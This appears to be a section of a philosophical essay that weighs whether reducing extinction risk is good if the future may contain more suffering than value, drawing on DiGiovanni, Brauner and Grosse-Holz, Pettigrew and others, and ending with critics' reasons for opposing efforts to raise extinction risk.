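Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, the next essay in the series, argues that a future's rarity among possible futures is a poor guide to how likely it is once something pushes towards it. Hardly any ways of shaping metal produce a flying machine, but aircraft are common because engineers set out to build them. Only a tiny fraction of possible genomes code for working wings, but animals evolved flight more than once because natural selection favoured it.

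The analogy gives less reassurance that people would know whether they had succeeded. Engineers could see when a machine failed to fly, but a society with the wrong theory of wellbeing might be content and so not notice its mistake, especially if it could engineer its members to like their circumstances.

People might also reach such a future while pursuing something else, just as the pursuit of private wealth has made humanity as a whole much richer. But people could improve their own lives without creating many additional good ones, and they could profit from creating bad ones. The essay therefore argues, as Christiano does, that deliberate effort matters most. It suggests that such effort might succeed if most people come to hold the right values, or if a minority holds them and trades with everyone else. These possibilities raised MacAskill's estimate of the future's expected value, given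 survival, from less than 1% of what it could be to 5–10%.

### Whether people would converge on the right values

Convergence would work only if most people with power reached the correct moral view and were motivated to act on it. They would need to want whatever is best, and to change course if they learned they had been wrong about it.

Present agreement about values isn't strong evidence that people's values will converge. Nearly everyone values health and wealth, but these are useful for almost any goal. Once people had plenty of both and could design new minds, hedonists would want to create bliss and others would want to satisfy preferences, which might be very different projects. Some agreement also comes from pressure. The Mormon Church gave up polygamy in 1890, after intense pressure from the US government and a revelation reported by the church's president. People have also reflected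 very little so far, and small differences between their views may grow as they reflect more, just as two walkers who set out in slightly different directions are close together after ten metres but far apart after a hundred miles.

Past moral progress often depended on victims who could protest, strike and organize. Chickens can't do that, and designers could make digital minds that never complain. This is a particular problem for anyone who hopes moral progress will remove accidental suffering, because the most likely victims are the least able to object.

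Advanced AI advisers could correct factual mistakes and bad reasoning, but people might not want to follow their advice. For example, if you suspected that after years of reflection you would stop giving your partner's interests any special importance, you would probably still buy them a birthday present. Great wealth might make people more generous, because selfish wants tend to be satisfied sooner than altruistic ones, though some selfish wants, such as a wish to own ever more galaxies, can never be satisfied. So far the effect of wealth seems small. The world's billionaires own about $16 trillion and give away about $50 billion a year, or around 6% of what that wealth would earn at a 5% return.

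Forethought's essay also argues that convergence is doubtful whether or not there are objective moral facts. If there are, they may be so strange that people would avoid learning them, or wouldn't care once they had. If there aren't, people who start with different values have little reason to end up with the same ones. To converge, even two classical utilitarians would have to agree on which experiences are best and which physical structures produce them most efficiently.

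That last difficulty is much smaller for severe suffering because, as Chi notes, people disagree less about what is bad. Convergence could therefore prevent a terrible future even if it failed to produce a great one. But people would have to agree about which minds can suffer, and they would have to care enough to act. Factory farming suggests that lack of motivation is the more likely obstacle.

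### Trade between people with different values

Trade requires less agreement. If Annie cares about recycling and Bob cares about litter, Bob can start recycling in return for Annie no longer littering, and both will think the world is better. The essay gives a cosmic version, in which most people want a common-sense utopia and a small group of total utilitarians wants as much happiness as possible. The majority could take the Milky Way and the utilitarians the other galaxies, and each group would get nearly everything it wanted. Groups could also share the same resources. For example, people who care only about bliss and people who care mainly about wisdom might agree to create minds that are both blissful and wise.

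These deals work because one side is easy to satisfy or because one thing can serve two purposes. If two groups both have linear values and each wants every galaxy for a different, very specific use, neither has much to offer the other, so each achieves little more than its own share of resources allows. The essay's rough guess is that if one person in a thousand has altruistic preferences, such people might make up about one in a hundred of those with linear preferences of any kind. They might then get around 1% of what they hoped for, which is very far from eutopia.

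Trade can also fail when a small group holds power, because the group may include nobody with good values who would offer the trade. A majority might ban goods that a minority values highly, even though the majority cares little about them. Timing also matters, because people who are still fairly poor might give up a claim to distant galaxies for a comfortable life, but once they are very rich, their remaining wants may be as unlimited as everyone else's.

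### Paying to prevent suffering

Accidental suffering looks well suited to trade, because the people who cause it don't want it. If improving the lives of digital minds is cheap, the minority who care about them could pay everyone else to do it. Suppose this minority has 1% of all income and the other 99% goes to owners who care nothing about their digital workers. If preventing 90% of the workers' suffering costs the owners 0.5% of their income, the minority can cover the cost with about half of its own. The owners don't need even the slight concern that Brauner and Grosse-Holz hope for.

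In the earlier model, this could change the sign of the result. For someone who thinks merely happy futures are worth nothing and gives the ideal a 5% chance, the expected value of survival was −0.04, mostly because accidental suffering contributed −0.05. If a deal on these terms prevented 90% of that suffering, the expected value would be about +0.005.

The deal depends on the price, though. If preventing the remaining tenth would cost another 20% of the owners' income, the minority would need about 20 times what it has. People who value others' suffering for its own sake would also have to be paid more, because the payment would have to be worth as much to them as the suffering they gave up. If there were few of them and they also wanted other things, the minority might still afford to pay them.

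Paying people not to cause suffering can also encourage them to threaten it. Forethought's essay gives paying to free a caged bird as an example of moral trade, but such payments can lead people to cage more birds, as in Tomasik's example of Buddhist animal release. If Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't, Alice can threaten to mistreat a great many of them unless he pays her. Bob then either loses his money or sees the animals suffer, and either way he is worse off than if Alice had never existed. If disvalue is simple, Alice can also easily work out what to threaten.

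Threats that people carry out could outweigh the benefits of trade. Suppose they use 1% of all resources and the other 99% goes to the best possible use. The future is then worth 0.98 instead of 1 if goods and bads count equally, but its value is negative if bads count 100 times as much. In a future that already falls short of the best, a lower weight on bads is enough to make the total negative. If the other 99% achieved only a tenth of its potential, the total would be about 0.09 with equal weights, but just below zero if bads counted ten times as much, the top of MacAskill's range.

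The result also depends on whether goods have an upper bound. On a separate view that bounds both goods and bads, a large civilization that carried out some threats would probably reach both bounds, so its value would be zero at best. If only goods were bounded, its value would probably be negative. On a joint view that didn't give bads much more weight than goods, a mostly great future would still be likely.

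Nobody has a good estimate of how many resources threats would use. By its own account, the essay isn't based on close study of the question. It says researchers are reluctant to publish on threats because learning about them can make them more likely. A legal system might help, as present laws against extortion do, but it would have to separate threats from ordinary bargaining. If Bob says he will be miserable unless Alice gives him money, he may distress her without breaking any law. It isn't obvious that groups with very different values could agree on where to draw the line.

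## What the dispute implies for work against extinction

Even if accidents, threats and missed ideals make the average settled future worse than an empty universe, preventing extinction might still do good. The universe might not stay empty without us, and if we survive, our descendants might see a bad future coming and avoid it. The moral view behind the pessimism could also be wrong. But other work might do more good than preventing extinction.

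### If others settle space instead

DiGiovanni gives a condition for when human settlement would be the lesser evil. Let our settlement be worth −*D*. If we die out, other beings settle the same region with probability *p*, and their settlement is *x* times as bad as ours. Extinction is then worth −*pxD* in expectation. Survival is better when −*D* is greater than −*pxD*, so *px* has to be greater than 1, which means

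*x* > 1/*p*.

Other settlers would have to be more than 4 times as bad as us if the chance of their existing is 25%, or more than twice as bad if it is 50%. The true threshold is probably higher, because a new technological species on Earth might take millions of years to evolve, and aliens might take billions of years to arrive. If late arrival let them reach only half the region, the threshold at 25% would rise from 4 to 8 times as bad.

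Nobody knows *p*. Arguments that planets like Earth are rare suggest a low value, while some models of how civilizations spread suggest a high one. *x* is just as uncertain, since we know of only one species that might settle space. Humans have extended moral concern from their tribes to strangers and partly to animals, but they have also committed genocide and built factory farms.

Brauner and Grosse-Holz expect *x* to be above 1. Our reflected preferences probably depend partly on human culture and brains, so our descendants should share more of them than aliens would. Several readers of a draft disagreed, because they expected their own reflected preferences not to depend on being human. Brauner and Grosse-Holz also expect aliens to care mostly about things we are neutral about, and so to create less value and less disvalue than we would.

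Those two expectations have opposite effects on *x*. Suppose that human settlement would create 40 units of value and 60 of disvalue, for a total of −20. If aliens created 100 units with half our ratio of value to disvalue, they would produce 25 of value and 75 of disvalue. Their total would be −50, and *x* would be 2.5. If they created only a fifth of those amounts, their total would be −10 and *x* would be 0.5. Survival would then be worse than extinction even if the aliens were certain to come.

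The simplicity of disvalue makes that last case less likely. If suffering arises as a by-product under almost any values, aliens would cause about as much as we would, however strange their goals. DiGiovanni makes this point himself, although it favours survival. But if value is also complex, much of what our descendants create may not count. Suppose both species cause 60 units of disvalue, aliens create no value, and our descendants create up to 40 units of value. If all 40 count, *x* is 60/20 = 3, and survival is the lesser evil when *p* is above a third. If only 5 count, *x* is 60/55, or about 1.09, and *p* must be above about 92%. So the more we believe that value is complex and disvalue simple, the less it matters who settles space.

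The aliens we would meet might not be typical. A commenter on DiGiovanni's essay argued that civilizations that want to spread life whatever its quality would settle more space than compassionate ones. DiGiovanni found this reasonable but wasn't sure that evolution produces beings that directly want to spread life. He also noted that a surviving humanity might fight these aliens, which could cause more suffering than leaving space to them.

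Extinction caused by a misaligned AI is a special case because the AI would probably soon settle space itself, so *p* would be close to 1. Brauner and Grosse-Holz think that settlement inspired by human values would be better than this on nearly all moral views. DiGiovanni very tentatively finds it plausible that the AI would cause slightly less suffering than humans would.

For someone who expects human settlement to be good, the possibility of other settlers could be a reason for or against preventing extinction, because their settlement could be bad or merely less good than ours. Brauner and Grosse-Holz therefore think this possibility should change pessimists' estimates more than optimists'.

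### Leaving the decision to our descendants

Preventing extinction has option value, which is the value of leaving a choice open for people who may know more. Extinction is permanent, but if humanity survives and our descendants learn that settling space would be terrible, they could decide not to do it.

To do that, they would need good enough values, an accurate idea of what settlement would be like, and the will to give up whatever they stood to gain from it. They would also have to stop every group that wanted to go, since any one of them could start settling. A little progress on each of these wouldn't help if they still fell short on one.

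People who met all these requirements would probably run a good future anyway. *Extinction risk reduction has little option value*, an excerpt from a master's thesis in philosophy, sorts possible future societies by whether they could change course and whether they would want to. Only a society with both the ability and the motivation could use the option, and most of the futures we fear involve societies that lack one of them. The excerpt also points out that the option could be misused, since a small group might end humanity when its prospects were excellent.

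Brauner and Grosse-Holz illustrate this by extending their table of invented numbers. On a balanced view, settlement was worth +100 under good actors and −5 under indifferent ones. On a disvalue-focused view, it is worth −10 and −100. If good actors came to accept the disvalue-focused view, they would decline to settle, so the −10 would become 0. Indifferent actors would settle regardless, so the −100 would stay. If all four cases are equally likely, the average rises only from −3.75 to −1.25.

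A separate model, which assumes a 90% chance that the value of the future lies between −0.9 and +0.9, gives an option value of 0.07. If the possible values follow a bell curve centred on zero, that is about a third of what descendants who avoided every bad future would add (about 0.22).

The value of the option depends on why we are uncertain about the future. Someone who trusts future people but can't decide how much weight suffering deserves has good reason to leave the question to them, while someone who fears that future people won't care has almost no reason to. DiGiovanni's argument from complexity falls between these cases, because in some of its bad futures well-meaning people try to create value and fail. They might be willing to stop, but they would have to notice their failure before they had spread too far to call anyone back.

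### Uncertainty about what matters

Chi's arguments from moral uncertainty and from unmet preferences are both reasons to give bad futures more weight than we otherwise would, but Chi says that neither shows we should focus on s-risks.

The effect of moral uncertainty on someone's estimate of the value of survival depends on which view they start from. Suppose that survival is worth +50 on a symmetric view and −300 on a suffering-focused one, in comparable units. Someone with 80% confidence in the symmetric view gets 0.8 × 50 − 0.2 × 300 = −20, although they think survival is probably good. Someone with 80% confidence in the suffering-focused view gets −230, which is less bad than the −300 they would get if they were certain of that view. Brauner and Grosse-Holz count moral uncertainty in favour of preventing extinction. DiGiovanni replies that most effective altruists start nearer the symmetric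 view, so for them it counts against preventing extinction.

Hilary Greaves and Toby Ord have argued that under moral uncertainty, the total view tends to outweigh other views when populations are huge, because the value it assigns them keeps growing while the value assigned by some of the others levels off. DiGiovanni points out that this doesn't favor happiness over suffering, since the badness of a future also grows without limit on a view that adds up suffering. If the number of settlements doubles, the +50 in the example becomes +100 and the −300 becomes −600.

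How much confidence suffering-focused views deserve is a separate question. DiGiovanni's main argument for them is that the symmetric total view implies what philosophers call the Very Repugnant Conclusion. On the symmetric total view, we could improve a world of very happy people who never suffer by replacing them with an even larger number of people in torment, as long as we also added enough people whose lives were barely worth living. Many people find this unacceptable.

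Giving suffering ten times the weight doesn't avoid that conclusion, because ten times as many barely good lives would compensate for it. To avoid the conclusion by giving suffering more weight, we have to say that some suffering can't be compensated by any amount of happiness. The exchange rate might rise steeply as suffering increases, so that 5 units of suffering need 10 of happiness, 9 units need 90, and 10 units are beyond compensation. But if even mild pain is beyond compensation, we get another odd result, that a vast number of pinpricks could outweigh a paradise. DiGiovanni answers that only sufficiently intense suffering might be beyond compensation.

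A view on which nothing can compensate for torture could also dominate the average, however little we believe it. DiGiovanni accepts that we can't simply let it dominate. Hardly any consequentialist would let a tiny credence in absolute moral prohibitions determine all their choices either.

Some evidence about what people value counts against the pessimists. Most adults have children or want them, and one commenter took this, along with survey results, as a sign that people care quite a lot about creating happiness, though the commenter allowed that these views might change after reflection. But the commenter also thought that many other values give little support to creating future people. For example, we want whoever exists to be free and treated fairly, but nobody is oppressed or treated unjustly in an empty universe.

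Most moral theories that aren't about producing the best outcome firmly forbid causing extinction, but they give less guidance on how much effort we owe to preventing it. Ord has suggested that humanity is a partnership between generations, and that letting it end would destroy what earlier people handed down to us. DiGiovanni doubts that we have to honour every such partnership, especially if doing so exposes later generations to extreme suffering.

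### Giving more weight to the worst cases

All these calculations assume that we should maximize expected value, but some philosophers think we may reasonably be more cautious. Suppose a birdwatcher can visit one nature reserve where she is sure to see 49 new species, or another where she has an even chance of seeing 100 or none. The second offers 50 on average, but choosing the first doesn't seem irrational, even if every new bird would give her equal pleasure.

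In *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, Pettigrew (2022) applies this kind of caution to human survival. He uses the philosopher Lara Buchak's theory, in which an outcome's weight depends on how it ranks among the possibilities as well as on its probability. The weight is *R*(probability of doing at least that well) minus *R*(probability of doing better), where *R* is a "risk function". If *R*(*x*) = *xᵏ* and *k* is above 1, weight shifts from the best outcomes to the worst. Someone with *k* = 1.5 would be about as happy with a guarantee of 35 new birds as with an even chance of 100 or none.

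Pettigrew considers four futures and measures their value in years of extremely happy human life. The last column of the table gives approximate weights for *k* = 1.5.

| Future | Value | Probability | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long and happy | 10¹⁹ | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 32 million |
| Middling | 10¹¹ | 99% | 98.5% |
| Extinction within a century | 10⁴ | 1% | 1.5% |
| Long and miserable | −10¹⁹ | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 6.7 million |

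The happy future is a hundred times as likely as the miserable one, so expected value strongly favours survival. But after the adjustment, the miserable future has almost five times the weight of the happy one. Pettigrew finds that for any *k* above 1.5, doing nothing would be better than a donation that slightly lowered the probability of a painless extinction, and a donation that slightly raised it would be better still. He stays neutral on whether we should accept this, but expects many readers to conclude that something is wrong with the moral theory he started from.

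The result depends heavily on the odds of the miserable future. If they were 1 in 100 million instead of 1 in 10 million, someone with *k* = 1.5 would again favour preventing extinction. If misery were as likely as happiness, a *k* of 1.01 would be enough to reverse the ranking. Pettigrew's model doesn't assume that disvalue is simple, since its worst future is as bad as its best is good. But anyone who thinks simple disvalue makes miserable futures more likely needs less risk aversion to reach his result.

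Pettigrew also argues that people who don't mind risk may have to act cautiously on behalf of others. A mountaineer leading a roped group she can't consult should turn back from a dangerous climb if some of the group would want to. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh (2024), in *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction*, suggest the simpler explanation that she shouldn't expose people to serious harm without their consent. They also show that we can't always adopt future people's attitudes to risk, because our choices affect which people will exist. In one of their examples, a parent can have a child now or a different child later. The first would grow up cautious and have either a very happy or a very unhappy life. The second would grow up to love risk and be moderately content. Whichever child the parent has, the choice will have been wrong by that child's attitude to risk.

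Risk aversion can also count against keeping options open. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh imagine two planets whose civilizations have a 70% chance of both becoming utopias, worth +100 each, and a 30% chance of both becoming dystopias, worth −100 each. Humanity can die out now or wait, with an even chance of gaining the power to prevent civilization on the other planet. With *k* = 2, even one such gamble is worse than an empty planet. Dying out now scores −2 and waiting scores −15.5, even though waiting might stop the second gamble. Waiting adds a middling outcome in which both planets are empty, and this reduces the weight on the best outcome more than the weight on the worst.

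### Preventing extinction compared with other work

Kowalczyk and Venkatesh also point out that if we can make a miserable future less likely, we should want a happy or middling future, rather than extinction, to become more likely in its place. This is true whatever our attitude to risk, and it applies well beyond Pettigrew's model.

A small calculation shows how the expected value of the future depends on where someone puts their effort. Let *S* be the probability that humanity survives and *V* the value of the future if it does, on a scale where extinction is 0 and the best feasible future is 1. The expected value of the future is *S* × *V*. Suppose *S* is 0.9 and *V* is 0.1. Raising *S* by 0.01 adds 0.001 to the expected value, while raising *V* by 0.01 adds 0.009. If *V* were −0.1, raising *S* by 0.01 would subtract 0.001, but raising *V* by 0.01 would still add 0.009.

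So improving the futures in which we survive is good whether survival is good or bad. Moorhouse and MacAskill favour such work because they think we are likely to fall far short of the best future, and doubts about the sign of *V* give another reason for it. Reducing s-risks is one way to raise *V*. If a future worth −10 has a 2% chance, and we could cut that to 1% by making a future worth 0 more likely instead, *V* would rise by 0.1.

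Cost could reverse the order, since preventing extinction is the better use of money in the example if a given sum can raise *S* by more than nine times as much as it could raise *V*. Brauner and Grosse-Holz think that work to prevent extinction can achieve a lot for the effort, because we know of specific dangers this century and have reasonable ideas for reducing them, whereas it is hard to influence values in a way that lasts for millions of years. They recommend that longtermists as a group do all three kinds of work, and expect people with very disvalue-focused views to prefer the kinds that don't aim mainly at survival.

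Work against extinction also has side effects, such as preventing smaller catastrophes. Pandemics and nuclear wars are far more likely to kill hundreds of millions of people than to kill everyone, and a civilization that rebuilt itself after such a disaster might have worse values or develop dangerous technology in a hurry. Brauner and Grosse-Holz roughly estimate that preventing these lesser catastrophes has about half the long-term impact of preventing extinction itself. Their attempt to determine whether survival is good or bad overall therefore doesn't settle whether a particular project is good. DiGiovanni agrees that a more cooperative world would be valuable, but says that people who mainly want cooperation should usually promote it directly.

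Brauner and Grosse-Holz quote several writers with suffering-focused views, who don't all agree about what to do. Gloor tentatively thought that, apart from AI alignment, reducing extinction risk was unpromising from this perspective and perhaps harmful. Tomasik had become less hopeful about it and recommended projects that reduce suffering more clearly. The philosopher David Pearce stressed that only humans or their successors could end the suffering of wild animals.

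In 2022, a team of five people set out to criticize Brauner and Grosse-Holz's conclusion, then each estimated the probability that reducing extinction risk has positive expected value. One said 85%, one said 50%, and one said 55% assuming classical utilitarianism is true. Another gave 95% for reducing the risk of extinction from AI and 75% for reducing the risk from other causes. The fifth gave only 30% for a hypothetical button that lowered the risk and changed nothing else, but 75% for real efforts taken together, mostly because work on AI alignment also reduces s-risks. These are hardly expert estimates, since the team started with little background in the subject. But they had agreed in advance to argue the negative side, and most of them still thought the work was more likely to be good than bad.

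The Effective Altruism Forum's Existential Choices debate in 2025 was about whether extra effort should go into reducing the chance of extinction or into improving the futures where we survive. One participant thought the far future looked bad on average on our present course, so reducing extinction risk would only multiply the harm. Someone asked why we shouldn't then try to increase the risk, since it would be odd if doing nothing were best when so much was at stake. Part of the answer was that people who hold this view can act on it without causing harm, such as by arguing in public that others should work on different problems.

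Longtermists may already have moved in this direction for other reasons. The essay *Why are longtermists so much less focused on human extinction these days?* describes a shift towards dangers such as extreme concentrations of power, which could ruin the future without killing everyone. The shift is the author's impression rather than a measured trend, and the essay suggests some causes may be sociological.

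### Why the critics oppose raising extinction risk

DiGiovanni explicitly rejects attempts to make extinction more likely, above all violent ones. They would discredit the cause of reducing suffering, so they would be counterproductive even for someone who thought extinction would be good. They would also betray the great majority of people, who want humanity to continue, and DiGiovanni thinks altruists should cooperate with people whose values differ from theirs. He also thinks moral uncertainty and common sense weigh against such extreme actions.

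An attempt to cause extinction could also bring about the futures that the critics fear. Pettigrew's model includes a charity that arranges a quiet and painless end, but Kowalczyk and Venkatesh argue that no such option exists. Extinction by consent would need everyone to stop having children, and even the founder of the Voluntary Human Extinction Movement doesn't expect that. Any other route would involve war or disaster, which would cause terrible suffering now and would be much more likely to leave a damaged, less cooperative civilization than to kill everyone. The survivors might still settle space.
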